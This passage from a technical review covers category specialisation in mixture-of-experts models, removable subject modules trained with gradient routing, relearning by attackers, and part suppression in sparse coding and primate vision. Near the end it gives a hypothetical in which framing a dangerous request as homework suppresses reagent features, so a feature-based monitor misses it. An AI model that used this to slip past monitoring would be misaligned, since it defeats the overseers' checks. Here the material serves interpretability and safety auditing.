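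Information about categories was also spread across the experts. Simple classifiers trained on each expert's output separated pairs of categories about equally well for every expert, including pairs of animals and pairs of objects. The model may not use all of this information, because the test included images that the router would not normally send to a given expert. Still, removing an "animal expert" could leave plenty of information about animals in the other experts.

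The division between living things and objects appeared in all three sizes of model, across ten training runs of each. Tangtartharakul and Storrs note that studies of the human visual cortex consistently find it too. The division may partly reflect the narrow range of categories in the training images. The models have only about 46 million parameters, and the researchers caution that the findings may not extend to large commercial mixture models.

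### How experts do on the four tests

Experts come closest to passing the selectivity test, but they vary widely. In Zhuo and colleagues' analysis, the Java expert is quite selective, judging by the content of its latents, but the expert for theology and role-playing games clearly is not. The deer example is a reason to check more than the router's choices before naming any expert.

No single expert could be sufficient for a subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, every token passes through eight experts in each of 48 layers, and through attention heads that all subjects share. A group of experts or neurons might be sufficient, and a pruning experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large it would need to be. When they kept half of this model's expert neurons, chosen for their importance to 11 kinds of text, its score on one programming test fell from 87% to under 1%. The score fell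 only to 63% when they chose the half using just five kinds of free text. A well-chosen half can evidently preserve much of the model's programming ability, but half is still a large group, and its neurons serve much more than code.

Independence is hard to test because there are two ways to delete an expert. An auditor can set its output to zero and leave the others unchanged, or remove it from the router's list so that the next expert takes its place. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, deleting the top expert by the first method leaves only the second expert's output, weighted at 0.27. The second method raises that weight to 0.73 and brings in the third expert, which would not otherwise have run. Any damage to other subjects under the second method could therefore come from the missing expert or from the replacement. Neither of the two large studies of language models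 measured the damage to other subjects from deleting a single expert or a single domain's neurons.

An auditor who removed only the most obvious code expert would miss many others, since one layer had 28 computing experts. Zhou and colleagues' larger sets of code neurons do better, since the models could no longer program without them. As with the wheel feature, though, losing the ability doesn't prove that the set contained everything relevant. Removing medical neurons didn't cause a similar collapse. The five models whose scores fell still got between 36% and 63% on PubMedQA, where answering "yes" to every question scores 55%. Scores that close to this baseline make it hard to tell how much medical knowledge remained.

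## Training a network so that categories get their own parts

In an ordinary mixture of experts, nothing in the training loss rewards a division by subject, so an expert devoted to medicine would arise only by chance. Developers who want specialised parts can change the training in two ways. They can divide the network into parts that compete for inputs and let each part specialise during training. This requires no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each part contains. Alternatively, they can label some of the training data and let only medical documents change the medicine part. An auditor then knows where to look for medicine, but the division depends on the labels and covers only the categories the developers chose before training.

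### Competition between unlabelled parts

Separate parts of a network can specialise even when nobody intends them to. The image classifier AlexNet had its convolutional layers split into two halves because it didn't fit on one graphics card. The halves exchanged information only at certain layers. In every training run, one half of the first layer learned mostly colourless edge detectors and the other half learned mostly colour detectors. Researchers call this effect branch specialisation. It shows that a split can organise simple features such as edges and colours, but not that it can separate categories such as animals and vehicles.

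A similar split near the end of a network produces modules that correspond more closely to categories. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of 512 neurons in a small image classifier into four modules. For each photograph, the network keeps the module with the strongest overall response and sets the other three to zero. Within that layer, only the module it keeps learns from the classification error.

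One module could easily respond most strongly to every photograph, so the training loss has two more terms. Softmax turns the four modules' responses into probabilities, and the loss adds the entropy of each photograph's probabilities and subtracts the entropy of their average over the batch. Entropy is 0 when one module has all the probability and ln 4, or about 1.39, when the four are equal. In a batch of two photographs, the terms total 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 if each photograph is assigned with certainty to a different module, and 0 if both are assigned with certainty to the same one. Training therefore favours assigning each photograph clearly to one module while spreading the photographs across modules. Neither term uses class labels.

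Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by mutual information, which is how much knowing the winning module reduces uncertainty about the class. Its maximum here is also about 1.39. It reached 0.65 on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network divided into the same blocks. Classes from one broad group, such as dogs, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network.

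The modules did less well on independence. Removing a module lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it, but also by 11 points on the others. In the ordinary network the losses were 32 and 22 points, so the gap was almost the same. The separation was clearer in the next layer, where the losses were 27 and 9 points. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 7 in the ordinary network. When the team instead split the first fully connected layer, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.2% in a single run. This fits the AlexNet circuits, in which classes share the early layers and separate later.

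### Wider layers and many more experts

An ordinary mixture adds its experts' outputs together, so even specialised experts can interfere with each other's results. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead used a layer with 768 experts and 768 output numbers. Each expert receives the whole input but supplies a different one of those numbers, and the router runs 38 experts for each token.

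To measure how readable an output number is, they had a language model describe it from passages where it was high, then rate how well the description fitted new passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so they also rated a description borrowed from a different output number. If *r* is the rating for the right description and *q* the rating for the borrowed one,

specificity = (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

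For example, if *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.25, the specificity is 0.6. The new layer had a specificity of 0.52, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary layer without experts and 0.27 for a standard mixture. The standard mixture had the highest rating for right descriptions, 0.63, but borrowed descriptions were rated 0.50, so most of that rating came from vagueness. A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary layer had a specificity of 0.49, about the same as the new layer without an autoencoder.

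The new model's loss of 2.42 was slightly better than the 2.45 of a model without experts that used the same computation per token. But it was 0.2 higher than the standard mixture's 2.22, which means the new model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (geometric mean). The standard mixture also had a third more parameters, so separation may not explain the whole difference.

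A readable output number covers much less than a category, as do the pieces that parameter decomposition finds. The model has 14,592 of these numbers across 19 layers, with labels such as "measurements and distances", and later layers can mix them again. Monet, which Mankash and colleagues list as a related design, also builds the structure of a sparse dictionary into a mixture of experts during pretraining.

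Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, used far more experts, up to about 86,000 in a layer. They trained each new layer, called a Mixture of Decoders, to imitate one MLP layer of a finished model, rather than training a language model from scratch. For GPT-2 small, giving each of 21,490 experts its own output matrix would take about 51 billion numbers. Instead, all the experts share one matrix, and each has its own list of multipliers, one per output number. The shared matrix and the multipliers together take about 19 million numbers. If the shared matrix produces (2, 5, 1) and an expert's multipliers are (1, 0.1, 3), that expert's output is (2, 0.5, 3).

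The researchers tested whether they could identify properties of a text, such as the topic of a news story, from the activity of a single expert. The best experts did about as well as the best units in transcoders, which are wide, sparse layers also trained to imitate a model's original layers. On the four language models they tried, the new layers increased the prediction loss less than transcoders did at every level of sparsity.

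The layers developed a shared expert on their own. It handles a basic transformation common to different tokens, so the other active experts can handle what differs between them. The team could also train layers without a shared expert, but these performed slightly worse.

### Document boundaries in place of labels

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, encouraged experts to form groups for subjects as broad as medicine or code, which none of the designs above does. Their method assumes that the tokens in one document usually share a subject. Their model has 128 experts per layer, including one that always runs. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts, such as the top 32. Every token in the document must then use experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random during training, because a model trained with one fixed size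 worked poorly with any other.

At first, the team calculated the usual penalty for uneven use of experts over only a few documents, which pushed each document's tokens towards different experts and made training unstable. Calculating it over many documents at once solved this, because different documents could then spread out over the experts while each stayed within its pool.

The researchers tested this by keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3. The same cuts lowered a standard mixture-of-experts model's scores by about 10 and 15 points. A single worked example from a test was enough to choose a good group of experts.

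This is good evidence that a group of experts, together with the attention heads and the expert that always runs, can be sufficient for a subject. It is weaker evidence about coverage, which could be tested by deleting the physics experts and checking whether the remaining three quarters of the experts can still do physics.

### Deciding which weights each document can change

When the data is labeled, the most direct method is to train one expert per domain. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each domain's expert trains separately, alongside a frozen public model. The router has a vector for each expert, and deleting that vector removes the expert. During training, the router weighs each expert only against the public model, so the design includes a bias term to help when all the experts run together.

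But training on separate data doesn't guarantee that the information will be separate. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures of handwritten digits. A compressed code learned only from the digits 0 to 4 could also be used to rebuild 5 to 9 quite accurately.

Gradient routing trains one network on all the data but controls which weights each example can change. Training normally calculates a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask, usually 1 to allow the change or 0 to block it. In the digit experiment, the network encoded each image as 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could change only how the network produced the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 could change only how it produced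 the last 16. Training also penalized large activations. A new decoder given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild images of 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The separation was less clean in a language model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on virology text, but by 1.9 on general web text. The team then retrained the model briefly on general text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and only 0.03 higher on general text. The model had evidently relied heavily on those neurons for other subjects too, and the removal became selective only after the retraining.

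Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prepare the model for the deletion by switching the assigned part off during some of the training. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently. If the aim is to remove biology, the rules are:

| Training text | Biology part while the network runs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Biology part only |
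| Labelled as another subject | Off | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

After training, the researchers set the biology part to zero, leaving only what the shared weights learned from the other two kinds of text. The shared weights have already learned to work without the biology part because it was off during training on the second kind.

The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The biology part had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles. The masked model predicted biology text worse than both, as intended. On the three related subjects, it did better than the model trained without all four subjects, but worse than the model trained without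 only biology. So it kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry while learning less biology from those articles.

The masked model took 350 steps of retraining on biology to match a model trained on everything, as did the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, took only 50. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly worse general performance. In the later steps of retraining, it recovered much like a model whose training data had left out only the biology articles and whose training had stopped early.

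### Several removable subjects in one model

A developer may want to give virologists a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) adapted gradient routing to produce all the versions in one run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP layer for each restricted subject. The restricted subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

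A batch of virology text runs through the shared weights and the virology module. It always updates the module and has a 50% chance of updating the shared weights. A batch of general text always updates the shared weights. In 20% of cases it also runs through and updates one randomly chosen module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without that module. With four modules, the developer can switch on any of 16 combinations after a single training run. Roland and colleagues found that using several modules together did not reduce performance, whereas LoRA adapters, small add-ons trained for each subject after the main model, generally interfered with one another.

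The results are reported as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the new model's loss matches an ordinary model's loss 60% of the way through training, and a ratio of 1 means that it matches the fully trained model's loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio for stories about alien encounters was 0.99 with the alien-encounter module on. The ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61 with the module for that category off. A model trained without any stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, because most of what it takes to predict such a story also appears in other stories. Deleting a module therefore can't bring the ratio close to zero, even when it works as well as filtering the category out of the training data.

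With the four restricted subjects and 800 million parameters, GRAM again came close to filtering. After training on about half a million tokens of a removed subject, GRAM models had regained about as little of it as filtered models, while a method that removes knowledge after training lost most of its effect. An attacker with much more data could probably recover part of the subject from any of these models. With both GRAM and filtering, as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those without a subject fell further behind those with it on that subject. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

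### What happens if 5% of the documents have no label

Real labels are never complete, so the network will receive some medical documents as ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where the language of every story was known. The category to remove was Spanish, which made up about 720 million tokens, so leaving 5% of it unlabelled would mean treating 36 million Spanish tokens as ordinary text.

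If the developer filters the data, all 36 million stay in the training set and the model learns from them. With gradient masking, both the Spanish part and the shared weights can change, so either or both may store the knowledge. If both do, deleting the Spanish part leaves a working copy in the shared weights.

Cloud and colleagues propose that most of what the network learns from unlabelled Spanish stories goes to the part assigned to Spanish, an effect they call absorption. Once the Spanish part has learned some Spanish from labelled stories, it also helps predict unlabelled ones. That leaves less error for the shared weights to correct, so they learn less Spanish. This effect is unrelated to feature absorption in sparse autoencoders.

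To measure how much Spanish still gets into the shared weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, then looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the masked model had after deletion. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, that amount was about 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. In their largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. If that range holds when 5% is unlabelled, those 36 million tokens would have the same effect as 180,000 to 720,000 tokens in an ordinary model's training.

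That is a large improvement on filtering, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than medicine is from biology. Absorption also doesn't fully explain the result. Spanish text changed the Spanish part much more than English text did, as absorption predicts, but it changed the shared weights almost as much as English text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

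GRAM gave a similar result on more realistic subjects. With half of all labels missing, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Entirely separate domain experts, in contrast, did badly with incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, which has one expert per domain, on stories that mention forests or trees. If any of these stories lacked labels, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions on forest stories. The general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories, so it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did.

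Absorption can also make it less clear what a module covers. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This helps a developer who labelled only a few examples of a category, but an auditor who deletes the "California" module may also remove some information about Texas.

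### The cost of less sharing

The main objection to separating categories is that learning one can help a network learn another. Medicine and economics both use statistics, for example, and a network that learns statistics from both has more examples. Wang and colleagues argue that dividing the data into fixed domains restricts what a model can learn and lowers its overall performance. They add that domain labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain and biased by the people who choose them. The loss of shared learning is clearest in DEMix, which has no shared MLP, so each expert must learn basic language from its own limited data.

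The measured losses from the newer methods are mostly moderate. Masking out biology meant losing about 5% or 6% of the training compute. In the original gradient routing experiments, performance on the remaining stories fell in proportion to the amount of text routed. GRAM's compute ratio on general stories was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering. In a test where the restricted categories made up a fifth of the text, GRAM's ratio was about 0.88.

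EMO doesn't use labels, but it still loses some performance. The EMO team describes its full model as matching a standard mixture, but it scored lower on four of the five groups of tests. For instance, it got 12.0% on school maths problems, compared with 13.9% for the standard mixture. It was slightly ahead only on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, with 42.8% to 42.4%.

The designers' best reply is that a network can still share most of what it learns across subjects. GRAM's shared weights run for every subject, and each module adds only what is specific to its own. On the story categories GRAM kept, its compute ratio averaged 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 for filtering. Roland and colleagues think GRAM benefits from learning all the restricted subjects together, whereas each filtered model is trained on at most one. Cloud and colleagues point out that any method of removal faces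 this trade-off, because general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. They claim only that gradient routing could plausibly achieve a better balance.

This reply is convincing about performance, but it weakens the case for complete removal, because whatever the shared weights learn about virology stays in the model after the virology module is deleted. Letting virology text change the shared weights more often makes the full model better at virology but makes deletion less thorough.

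Later training may also change how the categories are separated, as fine-tuning changed the importance of individual neurons in OLMoE. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, would strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer who relies on a removable virology module should therefore repeat the deletion tests on the finished model.

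## How a whole could suppress the features of its parts

Training a network to separate categories does not resolve how to handle features they share, such as the door feature used for both cars and houses. The feature for a whole object could suppress the features for its parts. A picture of a car would then activate "car" but not "wheel" or "door", and a part feature would activate only when no active whole-object feature accounted for that part. Some image models work partly like this, and neuroscientists have looked for a similar effect in the brain.

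### Explaining away

The idea comes from reasoning about causes. Suppose that each morning there is a 10% chance of rain and, independently, a 10% chance that a sprinkler runs. Either one wets the lawn, and nothing else does. If the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 10%, because the sprinkler already explains the wet lawn.

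Sparse coding, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, has a similar effect on latents. When two latents could each account for the same part of an activation, the penalty on activity usually favors using only one. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2019) describe this as explaining away, in which the dominant causes stay active and the alternatives drop out, in *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities*.

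However, a car and its wheels are not alternatives, and finding a car in a photograph makes a wheel more likely. If the car latent suppresses the wheel latent, the wheel latent's activation can be zero even when a wheel is present, because that latent would add nothing to what the car latent already represents. An auditor who sees only the zero can't tell whether the wheel is absent or its latent was suppressed.

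### Competition within one dictionary

A dictionary with three latents is enough to show the effect. Its directions are (1, 0) for "wheel", (0, 1) for "door" and (1, 1)/√2 for "car", which is the sum of the other two, scaled to length 1. The aim is to minimise half the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the total activation.

A one-pass encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction and subtracts a threshold of 0.1. For a car, (1, 1), the dot products are 1, 1 and 1.41, so all three latents fire. Together they describe the car twice, once as a whole and once as parts. Adding the three directions, each scaled by its dot product, would give (2, 2).

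Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, use an older method, the locally competitive algorithm, in which latents inhibit each other over many small steps. Each latent has an internal level *u*ᵢ and fires with strength *f*ᵢ, the amount by which *u*ᵢ exceeds the threshold. If *x* is the input and *d*ᵢ is the latent's direction, the update rule is

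change in *u*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ·*x* − *u*ᵢ − Σⱼ (*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ

where the sum covers all the other latents. The first term is the drive from the input, and the second makes the level decay if nothing sustains it. The third is inhibition, which is stronger from latents that are more active or point in a more similar direction. The wheel and the door are perpendicular, so they don't inhibit each other, but each has a dot product of 0.71 with the car.

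When the input is (1, 1), the car latent settles at 1.41 − 0.1 = 1.31. It inhibits the wheel latent by 0.71 × 1.31 = 0.93, leaving a net drive of 0.07. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the wheel latent turns off, and the door latent does too for the same reason. The loss is about 0.14 with the car latent alone, compared with 0.19 with the wheel and door latents at 0.9 each. The difference grows with the number of parts. An object with nine equal parts needs one latent at a strength of about 3 instead of nine latents at about 1.

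A loose wheel, (1, 0), produces the opposite result. The wheel feature settles at 0.9 and inhibits the car feature from 0.71 to 0.07, so only the wheel feature fires.

When a car's wheel is unusually prominent, (1.5, 1), the car latent settles at 1.36, which accounts for 0.96 of the wheel's 1.5 and 0.96 of the door's 1. The door latent stays at zero, but the wheel has 0.54 left over, so its latent fires at 0.44 after the threshold. The wheel latent shows only the part of the wheel that the car latent doesn't account for, and anyone who read it as the amount of wheel in the picture would badly underestimate that amount.

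### Predictions from a higher layer

A network with several layers may represent the car in a higher layer than the wheel. In predictive coding, which Rao and Ballard introduced as a model of vision in 1999, the higher layer sends down a prediction of the lower layer's activity, and the lower layer sends up the error, the difference between its activity and the prediction.

Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, add this to a sparse dictionary. If *x̂* is the lower layer's reconstruction of its input, *p*ᵢ is the prediction for latent *i*, λ is the sparsity penalty and η is a small step size, the rule is

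new *f*ᵢ = max(0, *f*ᵢ + η[*d*ᵢ·(*x* − *x̂*) − (*f*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) − λ])

The first term in the square brackets pulls the latent towards the value that best reconstructs the input, and the second pulls it towards the prediction from above.

Under this rule, a part stays active when the whole predicts it correctly. Suppose the evidence for a wheel is 1, the car predicts a wheel of 0.9, and λ is 0.1. The wheel latent settles at 0.9, as it would without feedback, while the error, *f*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, falls to zero. Predictive coding therefore hides the wheel only if an auditor records the errors instead of the estimates.

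If the picture contains no wheel but the prediction from the car is still 0.9, the wheel estimate settles at 0.4 because the feedback partly fills in the missing wheel.

### Multiplicative gating

A whole can also scale its parts up or down. Konkle and Alvarez (2023), in *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*, run each image through a network twice. On the second pass, signals from higher layers in the first pass change the output of some lower layers. If *L* is a lower layer's ordinary output and *F* is the feedback, which the network computes from the higher layer with learned weights, then

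new output = *L* + *L* × *F*

A positive feedback value *F* amplifies a feature and a negative one weakens it. If *L* is zero, the output stays at zero whatever the value of *F*, so the gate can suppress a wheel feature but can't create one.

The table compares the mechanisms when an active car feature predicts a wheel feature of 0.9. The penalty or threshold is 0.1 for competition and predictive coding, and *F* is −0.9 for gating.

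| Recorded value | Evidence for wheel is 1 | Evidence for wheel is 1.5 | No wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predictive coding, estimate | 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.4 |
| Predictive coding, error | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Gating | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |

Competition leaves the unexpected part of a strong wheel clearly visible, but outputs zero for both an ordinary wheel and a missing one. The predictive error distinguishes all three cases. Gating reduces the whole signal to a tenth, so it shrinks the unexpected part along with the part the car predicted.

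### What feedback does in image models

The car example leaves open whether real networks behave the same way. In the 2020 study, Boutin and colleagues compared two-layer networks that differed only in whether they had feedback. They trained both on four image sets showing objects, handwritten digits and faces. Across the first-layer sparsity levels they tested, feedback lowered the second layer's reconstruction error by an average of 42% to 73%, depending on the image set, and changed the first layer's error by no more than 7% in either direction. The network with feedback also needed fewer steps to settle.

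Feedback made the parts much easier to predict from the wholes, and the parts still described the image almost as well. The second layer's features also covered a wider range of images. But the first layer was now a compromise between matching the image and matching the second layer's predictions. The study also covered only two layers.

In a 2019 model, Boutin and colleagues varied the feedback strength in a two-layer network whose first layer detects edges. Switching feedback on raised the share of active first-layer units by 8.7% for ordinary photographs and 4.7% for faces, whereas the share should have fallen if feedback mainly silenced parts. Around edges of a given orientation, activity fell by 28% at the centre but rose by 16% further along the line of the edge.

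The second layer responds to longer contours, so this looks like a whole partly suppressing one piece of a contour while supporting the pieces that should continue it. The support gave a small but consistent improvement on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the similarity between the first layer's reconstructions of photographs and the clean originals rose from 0.03 without feedback to 0.06 with the strongest feedback, where 1 is a perfect match.

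Springer and colleagues also describe feedback that supports the parts of the winning object. In their example, an image patch contains both cat-like and dog-like features. When a higher-level dog neuron becomes active, it inhibits the cat-like features and reinforces the dog-like ones. This is close to explaining away in the original sense, because a cat and a dog are alternatives. The feedback would not suppress the features for the dog's own parts, such as its ears.

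Springer and colleagues tested their sparse network on recognising the actress Halle Berry among photographs of other people. Tiny changes to the images, designed to fool one ordinary network, also greatly reduced the accuracy of four others but hardly affected the sparse network. They attribute this partly to feedback, which makes the representation settle into a stable state that small changes rarely disturb. However, the comparison did not include the same network without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from that of sparse coding. Attacks designed for the sparse network itself did succeed.

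An older family of models shows how a network could keep correct parts and discard wrong ones. *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing* (Yuille and Mottaghi, 2013) describes models that build objects from shared parts. The letters T and L, for example, both consist of a horizontal and a vertical bar in different positions. A first pass works upwards and scores every candidate part and object. A second pass works downwards from the best object, keeps the parts that belong to it and eliminates false candidates.

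These models have to keep the parts because the parts hold details that the whole lacks. The whole stores only a rough position, such as "a cow on the right side of the field", and the parts store the positions of the legs. Different wholes can also share a type of part, so a bar can belong to a T in one image and an L in another. These models may be better for auditing than ones that silence the parts, because they show which whole each part was used for.

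### Recordings from face areas in monkeys

The most direct evidence that a whole can reduce the response to its parts comes from brains. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo, 2018) reports recordings from three areas of the macaque brain that respond strongly to faces. Signals pass from the posterior area through the central one to the anterior one. The same laboratory had earlier found that the posterior area responds mainly to parts of faces, especially those around the eyes.

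They cut the eyes, nose and mouth out of a photograph of a monkey's face and placed them in different positions on its outline. From these images they chose 21 that each produced at least 90% of the posterior area's early response to a whole face. Eight of the arrangements could belong to a face seen from the front. The other 13, such as one with a single eye in the middle, could not.

Between 60 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, the posterior area responded about equally to normal and impossible arrangements. By 100 to 130 milliseconds, its response to the normal arrangements had fallen by 18%, while its response to the impossible ones had not changed significantly. The share of posterior recording sites that preferred normal arrangements fell from 66% to 34%. In the anterior area, that share was 78% in both periods.

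We would expect this if the anterior area recognises a face and predicts its parts, so that only unexpected parts produce a strong response. The timing also fits, because images that produced strong early responses in the central and anterior areas tended to produce weak later responses in the posterior area, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.36. The posterior area's own early response hardly predicted its later one.

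Issa and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- **Adaptation.** Neurons that fire strongly at first may fire less soon afterwards. But when the team chose images separately for each site, so that the early responses to both groups were nearly equal, the later difference remained.
- **Attention or surprise.** These usually take hundreds of milliseconds, and the change took about 30. Surprise should also have raised the anterior area's response to the impossible faces, but that area preferred the normal ones.
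- **Competition or normalisation within an area.** Normalisation divides each neuron's response by the activity around it. In the team's simulations, neither this nor mutual inhibition reproduced the reversal, because two images that start with similar responses tend to keep them.
- **Feedback that strengthens the best interpretation.** This should make the preference for normal faces grow, not shrink.

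Only simulations in which some units carried prediction errors matched the recordings well. However, the team tested only the standard form of normalisation and acknowledges that broader forms, which can include feedback from other areas, might also fit.

The recordings also don't show where the suppression comes from. It could come from the higher areas or from circuits inside the posterior area, and nobody had switched off the higher areas to find out. In the best-fitting simulation, the network computed the errors but did not use predictions from above to revise its estimates. Versions that did use those predictions also fitted well. The errors might therefore help the brain learn from an image rather than recognise it.

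The effect was also partial. The 18% fall was much smaller than the wheel latent's drop to zero. About 60% of sites did not change their preference significantly, and the team thinks these may carry the estimates while others carry the errors. In the later period, the posterior area still responded much more to faces than to other objects.

The review *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (2020) describes a related experiment by Schwiedrzik and Freiwald. They trained monkeys to associate pairs of faces, then showed them pairs that broke the pattern. In the lowest of three face areas, the response to a face turned the wrong way faded faster than the response to the wrong individual. This makes sense if a low-level area can correct a mistaken angle on its own but needs new predictions from higher areas to correct a mistaken identity.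 The monkeys' expectations came from learned pairs rather than from the parts of one face, so the experiment is better evidence for prediction errors in general than for a whole suppressing its parts.

### How this differs from absorption

A latent in a sparse autoencoder can be silent without being inhibited. In feature absorption, the general "animal" latent is silent for dogs because a more specific latent replaces it, which requires no feedback. This differs from the car example, where the whole replaces its parts.

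The more important difference between absorption and competition is when the suppression arises. In absorption, training builds it into the encoder's weights, so the animal latent is zero for a dog regardless of the dog latent's activation. In competition, the car feature suppresses the wheel feature while the model processes an input, and only if the car feature is active.

An auditor can distinguish the two cases by switching off the latent that seems responsible for the low activations. Switching off "dog" leaves the animal latent at zero, but when the auditor switches off "car" and lets the remaining latents settle again, the wheel and door latents both rise to 0.9.

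That recovery makes ablation misleading. Switching off the car latent only changes the reconstruction from (0.93, 0.93) to (0.9, 0.9), so an auditor might conclude that the latent hardly matters, even though it had produced the whole reconstruction. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the regular ones are off, make ablation misleading in much the same way. Removing a vehicle module that contained "car" but not its parts would also leave behind a working description of cars.

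### Where suppression could happen in a transformer

A standard transformer has no loop in which features in the same layer could adjust each other's activations. The neurons in an MLP layer all compute their activations at once from the same input and have no connections to each other, so if "wheel" and "car" are neurons in the same layer, neither can inhibit the other. If "car" is in a later layer, it can't inhibit "wheel" either, because the wheel neuron's activation has already been computed.

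A language model does have one feedback loop, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. A conclusion from a late layer can reach the early layers this way, but only after the model has written it out as text. Attention doesn't provide a shortcut, because each layer reads only what earlier layers computed for the current and previous tokens.

Later layers can still cancel what earlier ones added. Each layer adds its output to a running total that the following layers read. A layer that detects a car could remove "wheel" from the total by adding the opposite of the wheel direction. Ordinary training doesn't rule this out. An auditor could look for it by comparing the wheel direction's strength before and after each layer.

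Developers who wanted stronger suppression could run the whole network twice, as Konkle and Alvarez did, and let the first pass gate the second. This would roughly double the computation. They could also let the neurons in one layer compete for several steps before passing on their results. Either change would alter the model, so developers would need to check how it affected performance.

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design that combines specialised modules with predictions between them, but the accompanying experiment has no feedback. Luthra trained a separate small sparse autoencoder for each of four kinds of prompt, on activations from the language model Mistral-7B. Only 6.2% of the latents examined were exclusive to one kind, compared with 5.0% after random assignment. Prompts of the same kind shared more active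 latents than they did with a single large autoencoder. However, Luthra did not measure this for a single autoencoder as small as the separate ones, so their size may explain the gain.

An auditor can also leave the model unchanged and have the features compete in the sparse autoencoder. MP-SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, already does something similar. Competition in the autoencoder changes only the description of the activations, so the auditor can always return to the originals. But if the model itself suppresses the wheel feature, the later layers never receive it.

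### Shorter descriptions that hide parts

Suppressing the part latents would give an auditor less to read. An ordinary photograph of a car would activate one latent instead of three, and the reduction could be much larger for realistic objects. Any part latents that did activate would also be worth checking, because they would indicate a loose or unusual part.

The same suppression makes it harder to work out what the part latents represent. The inputs that most activate a suppressed wheel latent would be scrapyards, shop displays and cars with huge wheels, so researchers might label it "detached wheel" or "damaged vehicle". A method that groups latents by whether they fire together would probably leave "wheel" out of the vehicle module. This kind of suppression is also incompatible with the requirement that a parent latent fire whenever its child does.

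The risk is greater when the network activates the feature for the wrong whole, which then suppresses the evidence that fits it and leaves only the mismatch visible. Suppose a language model has a feature for "chemistry homework" that suppresses features for particular reagents, because homework often mentions them. If someone presents a dangerous request as homework, the reagent features could be suppressed when an auditor most needs them, and a monitor that checked only those features would miss the request. This case is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how it could happen.

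The mechanism determines how much of the mismatch remains. Competition preserves most of it, as in the example with the extra 0.5 of a wheel, while a strong negative gate hides it. Predictive feedback can also create false evidence for parts that the wrong whole predicts.

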